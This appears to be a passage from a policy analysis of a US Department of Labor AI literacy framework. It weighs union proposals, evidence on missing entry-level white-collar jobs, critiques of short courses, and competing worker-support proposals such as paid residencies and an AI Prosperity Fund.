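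The hospital clerk has too little time to check 40 AI-written summaries a day, and a better course would only make the clerk more aware of the problem. A union might win the clerk more time by bargaining for a lower quota, or for a rule requiring the hospital to count checking as part of the job.

The AFL-CIO criticizes "low-quality band-aid training programs" but wants unions and employers to run AI and digital literacy programs together, including through Registered Apprenticeships. The Department also favors apprenticeships, which have some of the better results in research on retraining. Unions have a financial interest in this proposal because their large network of training centers would probably receive more of the money.

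Only about 10% of US workers belong to a union, which is a difficulty for the union agenda. Steffens wants Congress to make organizing easier, but that could take years, and the twelve people in the job center's course need help this month. Job seekers also have no employer to bargain with.

That is a good reason to teach AI literacy now. It doesn't explain why the Department's advice to employers, which is voluntary anyway, leaves out consulting staff. The Department could recommend in two sentences that employers ask staff before choosing an AI tool and give them time to check its output. Income support and a right to appeal would need new laws or contracts, so their absence is a fault of AI labor policy rather than of the framework.

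### Jobs that disappear or never open

A worker can be good with AI and still not find a job. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) estimates that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. The paper comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

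The researchers attribute the gap to people "not being hired in the first place" rather than to layoffs. This matters for training policy because much of the support for displaced workers starts with a layoff, which a graduate who never gets a first office job hasn't had.

The researchers name AI only as a possible cause. Higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The size of the gap also depends on the assumed trend in job growth. If factors unrelated to AI had lowered annual white-collar job growth by 0.2 percentage points after 2019, the expected total would be about 460,000 jobs lower and the gap almost a third smaller.

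Entry-level postings are slightly better evidence. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of all postings in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share in the broader economy hardly changed. But that average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, when some of these industries may have hired unusually many beginners.

Newer figures suggest the opposite. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that openings rose by 214,000 in October 2026. Finance and insurance added 162,000 openings, and professional and business services added 108,000. Both fields seem to be among the most vulnerable to AI. Openings in all other industries combined must therefore have fallen. However, this is only one month of data, and openings don't always lead to hires; the hiring rate stayed at 3.4%.

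If AI is the main cause of the missing jobs, literacy training is a weak remedy. It might help the job center's bookkeeper win one of the remaining openings, but it won't create more of them. Many people would need to change occupation, and a lack of AI skills may not be their main obstacle. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million workers in declining occupations may need new jobs (the range is six to 16 million). Only about one in seven could move with little or no retraining. Roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certification, and much of the growth is in health care, construction and management. These are projections, but a warehouse worker who wants a hospital job needs the certificate the hospital requires more than a lesson on prompts.

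Fewer entry-level jobs would also undermine the framework's approach. The Department wants workers to judge AI's output using knowledge of their field, and people get much of that knowledge by doing routine work as beginners. An accountant who has reconciled hundreds of accounts by hand can see when an AI tool has matched the wrong payment. If employers give that work to AI, new accountants will have less experience to help them catch its mistakes.

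The Department can answer that AI literacy matters more when jobs are scarce. If a third of entry-level jobs require AI skills, someone without them can compete only for the other two-thirds. It also has other programs for people who lose their jobs, including the Rapid Reskill grants, and never presented the framework as a plan for mass unemployment. These points are fair, but the framework addresses workers' fears about job security only by offering the prospect of higher productivity and advancement, which is too optimistic for someone whose occupation is shrinking. The Department could at least advise counselors to discuss whether a client should stay in the field before the client chooses an AI course.

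### Courses that are too short

Some critics accept that workers need AI skills but doubt that people can learn them in a few hours. In its August 2026 proposal for Colorado, the Federation of American Scientists argues that access to a language model "is not evidence of job-ready skill". It gives the example of a county employee who uses an agent to look up policy, draft a notice to residents with sources, flag missing facts, and then stop for approval. The employee still has to decide whether AI suits the task, protect private information, test the agent on difficult cases, correct its errors, and explain the decision.

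A week of text messages won't prepare anyone for that, and the Princeton researchers found even the quizzes in the Department's course too easy. The Colorado pilot would have people practice on work tasks. It would run in one metropolitan and one rural region, where existing workforce centers, colleges and libraries could offer the training locally. Colorado's technology office already offers AI training, but only to state employees and contractors.

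The Department calls foundational AI literacy "only the starting point" and recommends routes to more advanced training. Someone who has never used a chatbot probably shouldn't begin by building an agent. Short courses can also reach far more people. A pilot with 1,000 places would train about one in 3,000 of Colorado's workers, while anyone with a phone can take the text-message course now.

But the framework has no minimum hours or test, so a provider can stop at the starting point and still claim to follow it. The Department could aim for both reach and depth by recommending the short course as preparation and publishing a longer one, with exercises and an assessment, as a model. In February it promised to look for good training models to share, and the Colorado design would be a reasonable candidate if the pilot goes ahead and produces good results.

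### What others would add, and who would pay

In December 2026, a task force set up by the policy group Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) and the chipmaker Nvidia published its final report, *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, with 19 recommendations on labor-market data, access to AI, education, help for workers and sharing the gains. The task force agrees with the Department about AI literacy and wants it in school standards and every college degree, but doesn't treat it as sufficient. Nvidia would benefit from wider use of AI, so its support for subsidized AI accounts isn't surprising, but several other recommendations do little for chip sales.

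For workers, the task force proposes paid residencies for beginners, changes to unemployment insurance, help for people displaced by AI, savings accounts for lifelong learning, and support for relocation. EconoTimes notes that none of these proposals has been enacted or has confirmed government funding.

Irwin and Brown describe a further-reaching jobs proposal from Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents. He would spend revenue from AI-driven productivity on new jobs in caregiving, education and public services. The aim is full employment, which would give workers more job offers to choose from and more power to ask for better pay.

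Some of these ideas would make literacy training more useful at little cost to it. Others might draw on the same money.

| Proposal | How it relates to literacy training | Competition for training money |
|---|---|---|
| Human review and appeals (AFL-CIO) | Workers could act on errors they find | Low, since employers would pay most of the cost |
| AI tools and devices in job centers, libraries and rural schools (task force) | Learners could practice | Low if companies and donors contribute as proposed |
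| National data on AI and jobs (task force) | Trainers could see which skills employers want | Low |
| Paid entry-level residencies (task force) | Beginners could use their skills and gain experience | High if training grants pay the wages |
| Learning accounts (task force) | People could pay for longer courses | High if the accounts replace existing grants |
| Unemployment insurance changes (task force) | People could afford to train for longer | Low if payroll taxes pay, as they do now |
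| Public jobs in care and education (Sperling) | Trained people would have more jobs to apply for | Low if AI revenue pays |

The clearest conflict is over the task force's proposed AI Prosperity Fund, which would pay for workforce development, help workers change jobs and support employers who keep their staff. EconoTimes lists AI industry revenue and redirected workforce funds among the possible sources of money. The fund could expand training if the industry pays for it, but a local board might lose the grant that pays for its AI course if workforce funds are redirected.

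A residency that paid half of a beginner's $3,000 monthly wage for six months would cost $9,000, as much as 30 places in the job center's eight-hour course. The course may be the better purchase for 30 people who already have jobs and want to use AI better. But if a graduate has applied for a hundred jobs without getting an interview, the residency addresses that problem, and another AI certificate probably wouldn't.

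Proposals also differ on when to spend. The task force would set labor-market thresholds in advance and expand support for workers when the data cross them. This avoids paying for a crisis that may not come, but hiring can weaken for years without setting off a trigger based on unemployment, so the choice of measure matters. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November 2026 by the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, puts more weight on acting now. It argues that uncertainty about the speed and scale of job losses is "no excuse" for failing to enact policies that can help workers today.
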